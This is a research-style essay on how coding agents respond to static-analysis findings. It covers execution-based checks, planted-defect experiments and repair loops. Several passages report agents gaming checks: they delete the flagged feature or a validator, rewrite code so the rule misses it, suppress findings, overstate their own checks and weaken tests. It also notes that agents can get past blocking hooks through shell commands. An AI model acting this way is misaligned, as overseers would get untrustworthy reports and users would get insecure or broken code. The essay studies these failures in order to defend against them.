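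CodeQL caught only 34% of the insecure cases in the same test and flagged 18% of the secure ones. The comparison favors FALCON, though, because its verifier received runs of attacks that the benchmark's makers had already written, while CodeQL had only the code. In normal use, the attacker has to discover the attack. GPT-5.4 exposed a violation in 20% of tasks with one probe per task, 36% with five to ten, and 40% with ten to twenty. The rate was still rising, so a program that passes ten probes may still fail a later one.

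### What FALCON changed

Le and colleagues compared four sources of feedback on CWEval, a set of 119 security-sensitive tasks in five languages. GPT-5.4-mini wrote each program and had five rounds to improve it. The benchmark's own tests measured the real progress, and neither the model nor the feedback sources had access to them. The table gives the change over the five rounds in percentage points.

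| Source of feedback | Programs it considered secure | Programs that worked and were secure on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model that reads the source | +16.0 | 0 |
| Language model that writes full security tests | +11.8 | −1.7 |

With FALCON's feedback, the share of working and secure programs rose from 61.3% to 86.6%, a gain of 30 programs. CodeQL's feedback produced a gain of eight, probably because its low recall left the model with little to repair. CodeQL's own count didn't overstate the improvement, since results on the hidden tests improved at least as much.

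The last row shows that execution isn't enough by itself. In that version, the model that attacked the program also had to predict the correct result, and the program failed whenever its output differed from the prediction. Some of the predictions were presumably wrong, and the coding model then changed its program to match them.

The gains were much smaller in full repositories. Le and colleagues added FALCON to three agent frameworks, each with four models, on the 186 Python tasks from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025). The share of tasks that passed the security tests rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 20.3% to 25.3%, while 71% of its tasks ended with working code, so most of its working changes still failed a security test after FALCON had checked them up to five times. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from running attacks, because the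 agents without FALCON had no extra rounds of repair and Le and colleagues didn't try CodeQL's findings in place of FALCON's.

### The reply from defenders of static gates

A defender of static gates can argue first that they take less time and computation than attacking a running program. Across six of the repository experiments, the attacker models wrote 24,515 probes for 1,116 attempts at a task, or about 22 per attempt, and nearly all of the probes had to run. Semgrep needs only the source text and was fast enough for Lunghi and colleagues to run it after every line. Le and colleagues acknowledge that execution adds overhead and may not always be possible. A program has to build and start before anyone can attack it, and it may need a database, a payment service or special hardware that the gate doesn't have.

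Execution also covers only the paths that some input reaches. The Android driver bug in Li and colleagues' paper appears only for certain negative numbers, which an attacker model would have to work out from the code or find by luck. An analyzer that covers all possible values doesn't need a specific input. Le and colleagues agree that static analysis can cover paths no test exercises and that a "secure" verdict from FALCON means only that none of the accepted probes exposed a violation.

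Repeatability matters too, as it did to Coverity's customers. A static rule gives the same result for the same code every time, but a language model may write different probes each time. If its probes expose a certain flaw in 7 of 10 checks, an agent that submits the same code three times has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting it past the gate at least once. The gate can prevent this by saving every probe that exposes a violation and rerunning it on later versions, but only if the model has already written a probe that exposes the flaw.

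Static rules can also easily match some of the flaws that agents leave. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, an agent using the Kimi-K3 model rebuilt a feature that imports YAML files. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all 4 security tests, because it loaded uploaded files with a default parser that lets a file choose which kinds of object the program creates. Two other agents used the safe parser. A rule against the default parser would have caught this flaw without anyone running an attack, and the fix is as simple as the XML fix that helped two of Lunghi and colleagues' three models.

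These points are good reasons to keep static rules in the gate, but a change without findings can still be unsafe, and the counts from SecEvalPlus and BaxBench are strong evidence of this. The evidence against blocking on a finding is weaker because it averages over many rules. Google's teams let a few very specific rules block commits, and these experiments give them no reason to stop. A successful attack can also justify a block, but a failed attack, like an empty list of findings, doesn't establish whether the change is safe.

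The two methods can also complement each other. Le and colleagues trained a small model with rewards for secure code. The model wrote programs that were both working and secure in 57.1% of test tasks when the reward came from a static analyzer, 68.7% when it came from FALCON, and 70.9% when the reward combined the two. The experiment used these methods for training rather than to gate merges, but it suggests that the analyzer supplied some information that the attacks did not.

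Neither static analysis nor a probe can enforce a policy nobody has stated. Once a company writes down that customers may see only their own orders, a probe can log in as one customer and request another's orders. The company can also write a static analysis rule that flags any query on the orders table that doesn't check who is making the request.

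## Whether agents repair the flaw or only clear the finding

An agent can satisfy a rule and leave the flaw in the code, even when the rule describes the flaw exactly. The analyzer shows only whether the finding still appears, and a finding can disappear for reasons unrelated to security.

### Four ways to clear a finding

An agent can clear the SQL injection finding in `find_orders` by repairing the flaw, deleting the function or suppressing the finding. It can also rewrite the code in a form the rule doesn't recognise, even though the visitor's text still becomes part of the database command. Other checks can distinguish some of these outcomes.

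| What the agent did | Finding | Build | Test of the feature | Attack on the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the flaw | Gone | Succeeds | Passes | Fails |
| Rewrote the code, left the flaw | Gone | Succeeds | Passes | Succeeds |
| Deleted the feature | Gone | Usually succeeds | Fails, if a test exists | Fails, with nothing left to attack |
| Suppressed a real finding | Gone | Succeeds | Passes | Succeeds |

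To confirm that an agent has repaired a flaw, a company needs evidence that the feature still works and that the attack now fails. Existing tests often can't show that the feature works, because a feature that an agent has just written may not have tests yet.

Fix rates measured on human developers rarely reflect these distinctions. Facebook counted a RacerD finding as fixed if the developer dealt with it before merging, and Imtiaz and colleagues assumed that a change to the right file at the right time was the repair. Both methods could count a deletion or a cosmetic rewrite as a fix. This probably did little harm when people did the work, because a developer who has spent a week on a feature won't delete it to satisfy an analyzer, and the colleague who asked for it would notice. But an agent whose instructions mention only the findings hasn't been told to keep the feature.

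Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) warn in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* that the disappearance of a CodeQL finding is weak evidence of a repair, although repair assistants are usually judged by whether a re-scan is clean and the tests pass.

Running the checker again is still much better than taking the agent's word. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that agents overstated their own checks in 13 of 32 reviewed runs, for example by reporting a clean result after an explicit failure. *ProdPilot* (Khalid, Asif and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prepares web projects for deployment and accepts a fix only if the checker that flagged the problem now passes. Across 23 sample projects, this second check rejected 25 of 237 fixes that the system had recorded as applied. A cleared finding is fairly safe evidence of a repair in ProdPilot, because 44 of its 50 rules take their repairs from a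 fixed template or from values already in the project. A model that writes its own repair has many more ways to make a checker pass.

### An experiment with planted defects

Wynter measured how often agents delete a feature to get rid of a defect. The experiment, published in November 2026, used 30 pull requests to ten open-source projects in C++, Rust, Python, TypeScript and Java. Each pull request added a small, plausible feature. Twenty-five of them contained a total of 31 planted defects, and the other five were correct.

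Three of the pull requests had a defect visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Eight broke a project convention, for instance by printing to the console from service code. Nine broke an architectural or process rule, such as a ban on importing web code into the data layer or a requirement that every new command have a test. The last five had two or three defects each.

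Three Anthropic models did the repairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 (small), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) and Claude Fable 5.1 (large). Each ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and attempted every pull request five times in each of three settings.

1. Alone, the agent had to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems the change introduced.
2. With findings, it had to fix what a commercial checker, CodeAssure, reported. The checker knew each project's rules.
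3. With findings and a deletion check, the agent also got a message if it had removed a file that the pull request added.

A separate scoring program counted a run as repaired if all the planted defects were gone and every non-test file the pull request had added still contained code. Wynter then built almost all of the repaired versions and looked for features the agent had removed from the files that remained. The last column of the table gives the share of runs that passed all these checks. Each row covers 125 runs.

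| Model | Setting | Defect gone | Feature removed (runs) | Repaired, builds and keeps the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Alone | 38% | 13 | 26% |
| Small | Findings | 86% | 19 | 54% |
| Small | Findings and deletion check | 91% | 7 | 69% |
| Medium | Alone | 72% | 31 | 46% |
| Medium | Findings | 97% | 29 | 70% |
| Medium | Findings and deletion check | 96% | 2 | 90% |
| Large | Alone | 80% | 44 | 45% |
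| Large | Findings | 100% | 17 | 85% |
| Large | Findings and deletion check | 100% | 0 | 93% |

Working alone, the large model got rid of the defects in 80% of its runs but repaired them in only 45%. In the other 44 runs where the defects were gone, it had removed the feature. A company that checked only whether the defects were gone would rate the large model above the medium one, although the two models repaired about the same number.

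The planted defect was usually in a file the pull request had added. Deleting that file restored the earlier code and literally satisfied the instruction to fix any problems the change had introduced. The large model deleted the file in 24 of its 45 runs on architectural rules. Deletion would probably be rarer for defects in older files, because the rest of the program needs those files to build.

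The findings helped most where the rule was not evident from the code. Working alone, the models repaired defects visible in the code in 14 or 15 of 15 runs, but repaired violations of architectural rules in only 5 to 19 of 45. With the findings and the deletion check, they repaired the architectural violations in 35 to 45 of 45 runs. The medium model with this support made successful repairs in twice as many runs as the large model working alone, at about a fifth of the cost ($0.17 against $0.91 per change).

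Wynter also tested general review by giving the small and medium models comments from GitHub Copilot's default code review, with no custom instructions about the projects' rules. The small model repaired the flaw in 32% of runs and the medium model in 46%, not significantly more often than they did alone.

### What the deletion check changed

Without the deletion check, the findings did little to stop the small and medium models from deleting features. The medium model removed the feature in 31 runs when it worked alone and in 29 with the findings, while the small model's removals rose from 13 to 19. With the check on, removals fell from 19 to 7 for the small model, from 29 to 2 for the medium one and from 17 to 0 for the large one.

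The check barely changed the share of runs in which the defect was gone. For the medium model, that share was 97% without the check and 96% with it, while the share of real repairs rose from 70% to 90%. A company that measured only cleared findings would have seen the cost per change rise by 13% to 42% and concluded that the check had no benefit.

The improvement in real repairs was statistically significant for the small and medium models. For the large model, it was only 8 points and could be chance, partly because nine of its rewrites in one project didn't compile. The agents had no compiler, and all 50 repairs that failed to compile were in Rust or C++. An agent with the usual tools would have seen those errors and might have corrected them.

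The deletion check also missed some removals because it looked only at whole files. In two Python pull requests, the planted defect was an import between layers that the rules kept separate. Some agents cleared it by deleting a validator, the code that checks incoming data, but kept the rest of the file. The program still compiled and no longer broke the layering rule. Wynter read the changes and found 21 such repairs across all settings, eight of them with the deletion check on. In a program that handles hostile input, deleting a validator to clear a finding about code structure could create a vulnerability.

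An agent may also ignore the message. With the check on, nine runs still ended with the feature gone. The checker had reported the deletion in six of them, but the agent didn't restore the feature in its remaining attempt.

### Edits to code that was already correct

Agents working alone also changed the five pull requests that had no defects. The small model edited the code in 64% of runs and the medium one in 100%. The large model edited it in 80% and removed the feature in the other 20%. When the agents worked from the checker's output, which contained no findings, they left the code unchanged in all 75 runs with the deletion check on and in every run with it off.

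That comparison favors the checker because the instructions differed. One group was told to review a change and fix its problems, which suggests that there are some. The other was told to fix the items on a list that turned out to be empty. Wynter didn't test whether a clean report would restrain an agent that had also received the broader instruction. The small and medium models each edited correct code in 12 of 15 runs after a Copilot review, so Copilot's comments didn't restrain them.

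In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in agents responding to bug reports. They prepared 200 tasks in which the reported bug no longer existed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Five recent models made undesirable changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first helped, but they then sometimes did nothing about partly fixed bugs.

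Agents don't edit this freely on every task. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 runs in which agents had resolved a task, and found that about 11% of the code units in an average patch were unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, 11 of 18 models left less unneeded code than human developers. The high rates in the other two studies come from tasks that implied a problem where none existed. A false positive also implies a nonexistent problem, and it gives the agent a file and line number to edit.

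### When the agent treats the findings as a complete list

In one pull request, the planted defect was a new required parameter on a shared function. Four existing calls didn't supply it and would fail. The checker reported only one of them.

With the findings and the deletion check, the small model corrected only that call in four of its five runs. The next scan was clean, so those sessions ended with three calls still broken. Without any findings, the same model repaired the defect in all five runs, either by correcting every call or by giving the parameter a default value. The two larger models fixed all four calls at once in every run by adding the default value, with or without findings.

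For this defect, a true finding made the small model's work worse. The company that makes the checker has since changed it to report all four calls. Wynter also suggests telling agents to look for related problems that aren't on the list, but didn't test that instruction.

Wynter ran nine free tools in their standard configurations, and together they found 8 of the 31 planted defects. CodeAssure, the commercial checker, reported all 31, though seven of them only in part. Among the free tools, the Rust build and its Clippy checks found six, Semgrep two, and Pylint and SonarQube one each, with some overlap. The other five found none. Pylint did better than CodeAssure on one set of four broken calls, flagging all four while CodeAssure flagged one. CodeAssure's configuration included the types of rule that the planted defects broke, so the comparison is stronger evidence for writing down a project's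 rules than for the quality of the checker. Semgrep and SonarQube also accept custom rules, but Wynter didn't try any.

Wynter works for the company that sells CodeAssure and discloses this. The scoring program doesn't use the checker, and the outcome of every run is public, but the same team wrote both programs and nobody audited the changes blind. Agents given findings also got different instructions and a possible second attempt, so the findings may not explain all of the difference from agents working alone. The result for the deletion check is more reliable, because the instructions, models and findings were the same on both sides of that comparison. But all three models come from one company, and most of the defects were breaches of project rules. Deleting a feature to clear a security finding would be just as useless, but the experiment can't show how often agents would do it.

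### Clean programs that are still insecure

Lunghi and colleagues measured security in a study where models received findings while writing Python programs. For the RiskyPy tasks, they reported the share of programs that worked and had no findings from Semgrep or Bandit. They also reported the share that worked and that a language model, acting as an independent judge, considered secure.

They applied both scores to Steering, Comment, and two versions of an older repair loop. Comment puts the finding in the code instead of the prompt. The repair loop revises the finished program until Bandit or Semgrep reports no findings. Each cell of the table shows two changes in percentage points compared with unaided generation. The first is the change in working programs without findings, and the second is the change in working programs judged secure.

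| Method | DeepSeek | Qwen 72B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +47.0 / +11.9 | +25.1 / −4.1 | +21.9 / −2.7 |
| Comment | +12.3 / −6.8 | +28.8 / +0.5 | +24.7 / 0.0 |
| Repair loop with Bandit | +43.8 / +13.7 | +27.9 / −4.1 | +27.4 / −4.1 |
| Repair loop with Semgrep | +48.4 / +9.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 | +28.8 / −4.1 |

The first score rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. The second rose significantly in only two, Steering and the repair loop with Bandit, both using DeepSeek. It fell in seven, though none of those falls was significant.

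A small example shows how the two scores can diverge. Suppose an analyzer flags ten working programs, five of which are secure, and the model clears all ten findings. It repairs two of the insecure programs and leaves the other three insecure. It also breaks two of the secure programs and leaves the other three intact. The number of working programs without findings rises from zero to eight, but the number that work and are secure stays at five. The two broken programs don't lower the analyzer's score, because they were flagged at the start and so never counted as clean.

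All three effects appear in the data. The judge rated roughly half of the flagged programs that worked as secure. Under Steering, the smaller Qwen's share of working programs fell from 72.6% to 57.5%. In 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases where a rule interrupted a model, the finding cleared and the program worked but was still insecure. This range is an upper limit on how often a model hid the flaw, because the model may have repaired the reported flaw in some of those programs and left a different one.

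The choice of score can also change which method looks best. When DeepSeek revised its own code without an analyzer, the share of programs that worked and had no findings rose by 16.4 points. Steering raised that share by 47.0 points, but the two methods were almost equal by the judge's assessment. A company that compared them by counting findings would conclude that the analyzer had greatly improved security.

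The experiment could have missed some real improvements, because each model had only 73 tasks and the judge's verdicts were imperfect. The gap isn't universal, since CodeQL's count didn't overstate the improvement in the experiment by Le and colleagues, where it reported few problems.

### Earlier repair loops

The repair loop in those comparisons comes from *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to have a language model repair its own code with an analyzer's help. The model wrote a Python function and Bandit checked it. If Bandit reported a problem, the model proposed several solutions and tried each for a number of rounds. The loop stopped when Bandit reported nothing. The two measures of success were the share of functions that Bandit still flagged and the share that CodeQL flagged.

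The table gives both measures for OpenAI's GPT-4 on three sets of tasks. "Simple request" means asking the model whether its function had a security issue and, if so, to fix it, without showing it any findings.

| Tasks | Measured by | Original code | Simple request | Repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PythonSecurityEval (470) | Bandit | 40.2% | 25.1% | 7.4% |
| PythonSecurityEval (470) | CodeQL | 17.9% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
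| LLMSecEval (150) | Bandit | 38.2% | 35.3% | 6.0% |
| LLMSecEval (150) | CodeQL | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| SecurityEval (121) | Bandit | 34.7% | 21.4% | 4.1% |
| SecurityEval (121) | CodeQL | 12.4% | 5.8% | 8.3% |

Most of the loop's apparent advantage with GPT-4 disappears when the results are measured with CodeQL instead of Bandit. The loop beat the simple request by about 17 to 29 points under Bandit, but under CodeQL it led by 2 points on the largest set and trailed by 2 or 3 points on the other two. Those deficits amount to about three functions each, so they don't prove that the simple request was better.

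The loop did better with CodeLlama, a weaker, open-weight model from Meta. The loop had the lowest rate on all three sets by both measures, although the differences were again much smaller by CodeQL's count. CodeQL misses many flaws, so it isn't a true test of security either.

Alrashedy and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired functions still worked. They acknowledged that a repair might break the program, and explained that tests were hard to write because the functions relied on databases and other services. A model that replaced every function with an empty one would have scored perfectly on both measures.

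Lunghi and colleagues reran the loop with independent tests, and its value depended on the tasks. With DeepSeek on RiskyPy, 66.2% of the loop's programs were both working and secure, the highest share of any method they tried. On SecEvalPlus, where the analyzers rarely report anything, the loop made almost no difference for any of the three models. On BaxBench, it rewrote the server address that the tasks require, and the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 2.4%. Neither Qwen model produced any working applications with it. Early reports that such loops fixed most vulnerabilities are thus mainly evidence that models can satisfy an analyzer. Some of the repairs were surely real, but we can't tell how many from the published rates.

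A stricter way to score repairs is to use known vulnerabilities for which the project has published a fix and a test. *Vul4Py* (2026) includes a vulnerability only if the exploit test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one, while the project's functional tests pass on both. If an agent hides the flaw from the analyzer without fixing it, the exploit test still fails. If the agent deletes the feature, the functional tests fail, provided they cover it. Most findings in new code have no such tests, because nobody has yet exploited or repaired the flaw.

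### Findings that agents suppress

Suppression is sometimes the right response, and some systems have agents do it deliberately. CodeCureAgent, built by Joos and colleagues, suppresses the findings it judges to be false. In Java, SonarQube allows suppression through a comment, which silences every rule on one line, or an annotation, which silences one rule for a whole method or class, including any code added there later. Joos and colleagues told their agent to prefer the comment, but if the agent uses one to silence a naming finding on a line that runs a database command, it also silences any SQL injection finding on that line.

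*AgenticTyper* (2026) uses suppression to protect working code. Its agents add type information to old JavaScript projects so that a type checker can examine them. If an agent can't resolve an error without changing what the program does, it inserts a suppression comment. The agent marks real bugs for a person to review and gives valid code a neutral explanation. After each edit in the first two of three phases, another check compares the resulting JavaScript with the original and alerts the agent to any change in how the program runs. Many suppressions in a project like this could reflect caution.

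There is little good evidence about how often agents suppress findings in everyday work. An unsigned and undated web page, *code quality signals analysis*, reports 2,283 suppression comments in 4,656 agent sessions. Of 1,304 sessions with errors and a known outcome, it classes 18.2% as properly fixed, 71.6% as using a workaround and 10.2% as unresolved. The page doesn't explain how it distinguished workarounds from repairs. Its errors include failing tests, which a suppression comment can't silence, and the suppression count may include comments that predate the agent's work. The page justifies further study, but its percentages are too unreliable to use for planning.

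Another unsigned page, *codified guidance is insufficient*, describes a project with 1,066 suppressions of a single rule on AI-generated code. It does not specify whether an agent or a developer added them. Either way, the rule was switched on and the project would have looked clean, but the flagged code remained.

Researchers have also reported coding agents weakening the tests meant to check their work, as Wynter notes.

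Suppressions are easy to find because each one is a visible comment or annotation in the change. A company can count the suppressions its agents add, check a sample and see which rules they concern. But no comment or annotation marks a flaw that survives in rewritten code, or a validator missing from a file that still exists.

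## When an agent should receive a finding

Infer's fix rate rose from almost nothing to over 70% when Facebook moved its findings from a nightly list to code review. Facebook's developers explained that during code review they didn't have to switch away from other work to deal with a finding, and that the finding concerned code that was clearly theirs. A company can also choose when to give findings to agents, but neither reason obviously applies to them, because an agent has no other work to interrupt and no code of its own.

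### Context switching

During a session, the model already has the task, the relevant files and its own edits in its input, so the agent can often respond to a finding with a single edit. An agent that receives the same finding after the session has ended lacks this context, so it has to locate the file, read the surrounding code and work out how to build and test the project, and the company pays for the tokens. This extra cost follows from how agents work, but its size has to be measured.

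An agent seems to need little time or money to rebuild the context of a finding. In GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), Copilot takes an existing finding, explores the relevant files, proposes a fix and reruns the analysis before opening a pull request. Producing the fix typically takes 2 to 4 minutes. CodeCureAgent, which also started each finding without any context, took 4.4 minutes and cost 2.9 cents per finding. These figures cover the whole job, so rebuilding the context accounts for only part of them. A developer would probably need longer just to understand unfamiliar code.

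A later agent can't always recover the reason for a decision, though. Suppose a user mentions during the session that other machines must be able to reach a server, and nobody writes this down. An agent that later sees only the code and Semgrep's finding has no reason to keep the setting that allows this access. This favors delivering the finding during the session, but the evidence is weak, because the models that Lunghi and colleagues tested had the requirement in their prompt and still removed the setting almost every time. Long sessions also lose information. When a conversation outgrows the model's input, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* warns that this can drop important details.

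Starting without context can even help an agent look for flaws. Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes a security plugin for Claude Code that uses a separate model call to review each change. The reviewing model doesn't see the conversation that led to the change, so that conversation can't bias it toward the original approach. Anthropic gives no measurement of how much this helps. If it does help, the best arrangement would be for a fresh agent to look for flaws and for the agent that still has the session's context to fix them.

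### Relevance

It often isn't clear which developer should fix an old flaw, but a company can assign any finding to any agent. CodeCureAgent's results on unfamiliar projects suggest that an agent doesn't need to have written the code to repair it. Agents may therefore be able to work through a backlog that developers would never touch.

GitHub built its product on this assumption. GitHub's *Assign code scanning alerts to Copilot for automated fixes in public preview* (2025) describes a version in which a customer first generated a suggested fix for each finding and then assigned Copilot to carry it out. Since July 2026 Copilot has worked out the fix itself, and it also accepts findings from other companies' analyzers.

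However, a person still has to review the resulting pull requests, even if a rerun of the analysis is clean, and both of the old reasons apply to the reviewer. At 2 to 4 minutes each, an agent could produce fixes for 500 old findings in 17 to 33 hours. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand and check each fix, the reviews will take about 83 hours, and somebody has to decide who knows the code well enough to do them. The ten minutes are an assumption, but reviewing would take longer than producing the fixes at anything above four minutes each.

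### Findings during generation

The earliest an agent can receive a finding is while the model is still writing. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep whenever a new line left the program syntactically valid. Their two methods, Steering and Comment, go back to different points after a finding.

Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the finding to the end of the prompt with a recommendation written in advance for that rule. The model continues from the cut. For example, if the model has imported Python's `pickle` library and used it to load a file, the cut removes the line that loads the file but leaves the import, and a model that has imported a library tends to use it. If Semgrep reports the same finding again, Steering therefore discards the whole program and the model starts over. The prompt holds at most two findings at a time, and the process ends after five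 rollbacks or when a round would repeat an earlier one.

With Comment, the model writes a short comment before each block of code to describe what the block will do. After a finding, the program rolls the code back to the last such comment before the flagged line and inserts a second comment there, worded as if the model were promising to avoid the issue. Generation then resumes.

Both methods save tokens because the model rewrites only part of the program. They used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many output tokens as unguided generation across all three models and three benchmarks. Methods that revise a finished program used up to 24.1 times as many. The table shows token use and running time for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on the RiskyPy tasks, where an unguided program took 445 tokens and 2 seconds. PromSec, in the last row, repeatedly rewrites a program to reduce the number of weaknesses Bandit reports.

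| Method | Output tokens (multiple of unguided) | Time (multiple of unguided) | Change in working, secure programs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 1.7 | 9.6 | +11.9 |
| Comment | 1.9 | 5.4 | −6.8 |
| Repair loop with Bandit | 9.8 | 8.0 | +13.7 |
| Repair loop with Semgrep | 8.5 | 7.0 | +9.1 |
| Self-revision without an analyzer | 18.3 | 18.0 | +11.0 |
| PromSec | 24.1 | 23.3 | −7.8 |

Steering used less than a fifth of the tokens of the Bandit loop but took longer. Running Semgrep after every line and restarting the model's request each time adds a fixed delay, which is large compared with the two seconds DeepSeek takes to generate a whole program. Across the three benchmarks, Steering took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long as unguided generation with DeepSeek, and 1.1 to 1.7 times as long with the slower Qwen 72B. Even the worst case, 9.6 times two seconds, is under 20 seconds, which matters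 little in a session that lasts many minutes. The token counts understate the repair loops' usage, because they exclude input tokens and the loops resend the program with every call.

Checking after every line rules out slower analyzers such as CodeQL, which would have to build up to 50 databases for a 50-line file. At one minute each, 50 checks would take 50 minutes, compared with one minute for a single check at the end. Most of these checks would also be useless. In `find_orders`, the path from the visitor's request to the database command isn't complete until the model writes the last line, so tracing the data earlier can't reveal the flaw.

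The experiment covered single files, not agents working in a repository, and current products don't offer anything quite like it. Anthropic says Claude Code's hooks, which run a company's own commands at set points, fire once per session, once per turn or around each tool call. An edit is one tool call, so a hook can check it as soon as it is complete but can't interrupt it halfway through a file.

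### How many rounds of checking are enough

When an agent fixes a finding, it writes new code, which needs checking again. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) follows this loop on much larger programs. In the study, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote ten standard Linux utilities in C from their manuals. The programs ranged from about 400 to nearly 20,000 lines.

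Once a program passed its tests and an audit against the manual, a fresh agent looked for security flaws. It read the source and could run static analyzers, compiler checks and tools that detect memory errors in a running program. The agent responsible for the code then fixed the flaws, and the program went through the audit against the manual again before the next security audit. The loop ended when a security audit found no high- or medium-severity flaws, or after 20 such audits.

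The smallest utilities needed one or two rounds, while `make`, which builds software from source code, needed fourteen. Later rounds found flaws that earlier ones had missed and problems that repairs had introduced. In `less`, a program for reading text files, one round fixed a failure to close a file. The next round found three more places with the same flaw, and a later one found the last. Shafique and colleagues suggest searching for similar code as soon as an audit finds one such flaw.

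They don't count the regressions from security repairs, but they describe how one arose in the audits against the manual. An auditor decided that `grep`, which searches text, should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, and an agent made the change. The next auditor reread the manual, found that a negative number means no limit, and had the change reversed. The second round repaired the damage in this case, but the first had cost money and briefly made a correct program wrong.

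After the loops ended, the researchers ran the programs on large amounts of random input, a method they had forbidden the agents to use. This exposed 5 distinct crashes and hangs in the agents' programs, 3 of which came from existing libraries, and 19 in the human-written versions. The audits evidently left few flaws that random input could trigger, but the researchers had no versions without security audits for comparison, so we don't know how much the repeated rounds helped. Random input also reveals only crashes and hangs, so this test would miss data leaks that cause neither.

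One clean audit is weak evidence that no flaws remain. Suppose two flaws are left and an audit has a 50% chance of finding each. It will miss both a quarter of the time, and the loop will stop too early. Requiring two clean audits in a row would reduce that to about 6% if the audits were independent, but they aren't, because a flaw that one auditor misses is probably harder for the next to find too. In `grep`, four audits and two sets of tests failed to catch a missing option. `make` passed more than 20 audits against its manual and all the tests agents had written for it, yet at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers discovered this only when they used it to build the Linux kernel and other real software. After a few clean rounds, a company will usually learn more from a different kind of check than from repeating the same one.

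The right stopping rule also depends on the checker. A deterministic static analyzer reports nothing new until the code changes, so the loop can stop once the finding clears and other checks confirm the repair. A language model may always have something else to report. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found the flaw in 74% of 265 vulnerable changes. In the fixed versions, it didn't report those flaws, but its total findings fell by only 13%. An agent told to continue until such a reviewer had no comments might never finish. A rule based on severity, like the one in the utilities study, avoids this.

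A loop should also stop when a repair reverses an earlier one, as in the `grep` case, because a person needs to settle a disagreement between two auditors about what the program should do. The fixed limits in use range from three to twenty. Anthropic's plugin sends the agent back at most three times in a row, Lunghi and colleagues allowed five rounds, and a guide by Scripps AI Enablement gives eight as the default limit for end-of-turn hooks in Claude Code. These limits prevent endless loops, but their wide range suggests that nobody has established when further rounds stop being worthwhile.

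### Where current products run their checks

Vendors now offer checks at every point from the first edit to the merge, but most of these can only advise the agent.

| Point | Examples | Can it stop the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Each edit | Text patterns in Anthropic's plugin; a company's own hooks in Claude Code or Codex | Only partly, since the agent may be able to make the change another way |
| End of a turn | A model's review of the change in Anthropic's plugin; a company's own hooks | No, but it can send the agent back to work |
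| Commit, or before the agent requests review | A deeper model review in Anthropic's plugin; CodeQL and other checks in GitHub's Copilot agent | No |
| Pull request | GitHub's required checks and merge protection | Yes |
| Existing code | Copilot's repairs of old findings; full scans by Anthropic's and OpenAI's security tools | No, they propose patches for review |

Hooks make sure that a check runs, whereas an instruction to "run Semgrep after editing" works only if the model follows it. *YUL* (2026), a paper on protecting agents from malicious software packages, explains that the program surrounding the model runs a hook whatever the model decides.

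But hooks don't reliably block changes. OpenAI's *Hooks* explains that a hook that runs after Codex uses a tool can't undo what the tool did. A hook that runs beforehand can refuse the action, but Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. Anthropic similarly warns that when a hook blocks edits to protected files, Claude can still change them with shell commands. To be certain of stopping a change, a company has to stop it outside the session.

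Anthropic's plugin checks code more deeply as the work progresses. After each edit, it searches the new text for patterns such as `eval(` or `pickle`, without using a model. Each pattern produces only one warning per file per session, which avoids repeated messages but means that a second `eval` in the same file produces no warning at this level. At the end of the turn, a separate model reviews up to 30 changed files for flaws that a text pattern can't recognise, such as missing authorization checks. When Claude commits or pushes the change, another review examines the surrounding code to determine whether a suspicious pattern is dangerous. None of the three checks blocks anything, and the last covers only commits that Claude makes through its own command tool.

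Companies can add their own rules at each level. For example, a pattern in Anthropic's documentation flags any query in a certain folder that fetches all records, with a reminder to filter by organisation. A similar rule could catch the missing authorization check in `find_orders` as soon as the agent wrote the query, if the company had stated who may see which orders.

Help Net Security's *Claude now reviews and fixes vulnerabilities as you write code* quotes Anthropic as saying that the plugin reduced security-related comments on pull requests by 30–40% in the company's internal rollout and benchmarks. That is encouraging, but fewer comments don't necessarily mean fewer flaws. The figure also combines the effects of all three levels, so it provides little evidence about the best moment to deliver a finding.

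GitHub puts its main checks later, just before Copilot asks a person for review. They include CodeQL, the project's own tests and style checks, and an automated code review. The required checks apply afterwards. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* notes that all of a repository's branch protections still apply to the agent's work, and that the person who requested a pull request can't approve it.

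OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a tool that scans individual commits or a whole repository. The tool builds a description of how an attacker might approach the program, which the customer can edit, and tries to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated environment before reporting it. It proposes a patch but doesn't apply it. Reproducing a flaw takes longer than matching a pattern, so a tool like this fits better after a commit than after every edit.

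### Matching the finding to the moment

No published study seems to have repeated Infer's comparison with agents, measuring how many flaws they repair when they receive the same findings at different times. Such a study would be easier to run than Facebook's, because researchers can give identical copies of an agent the same finding during the session, at review and a month later. Until someone does, the choice of timing rests on the cost figures above and on reasoning about what each check needs.

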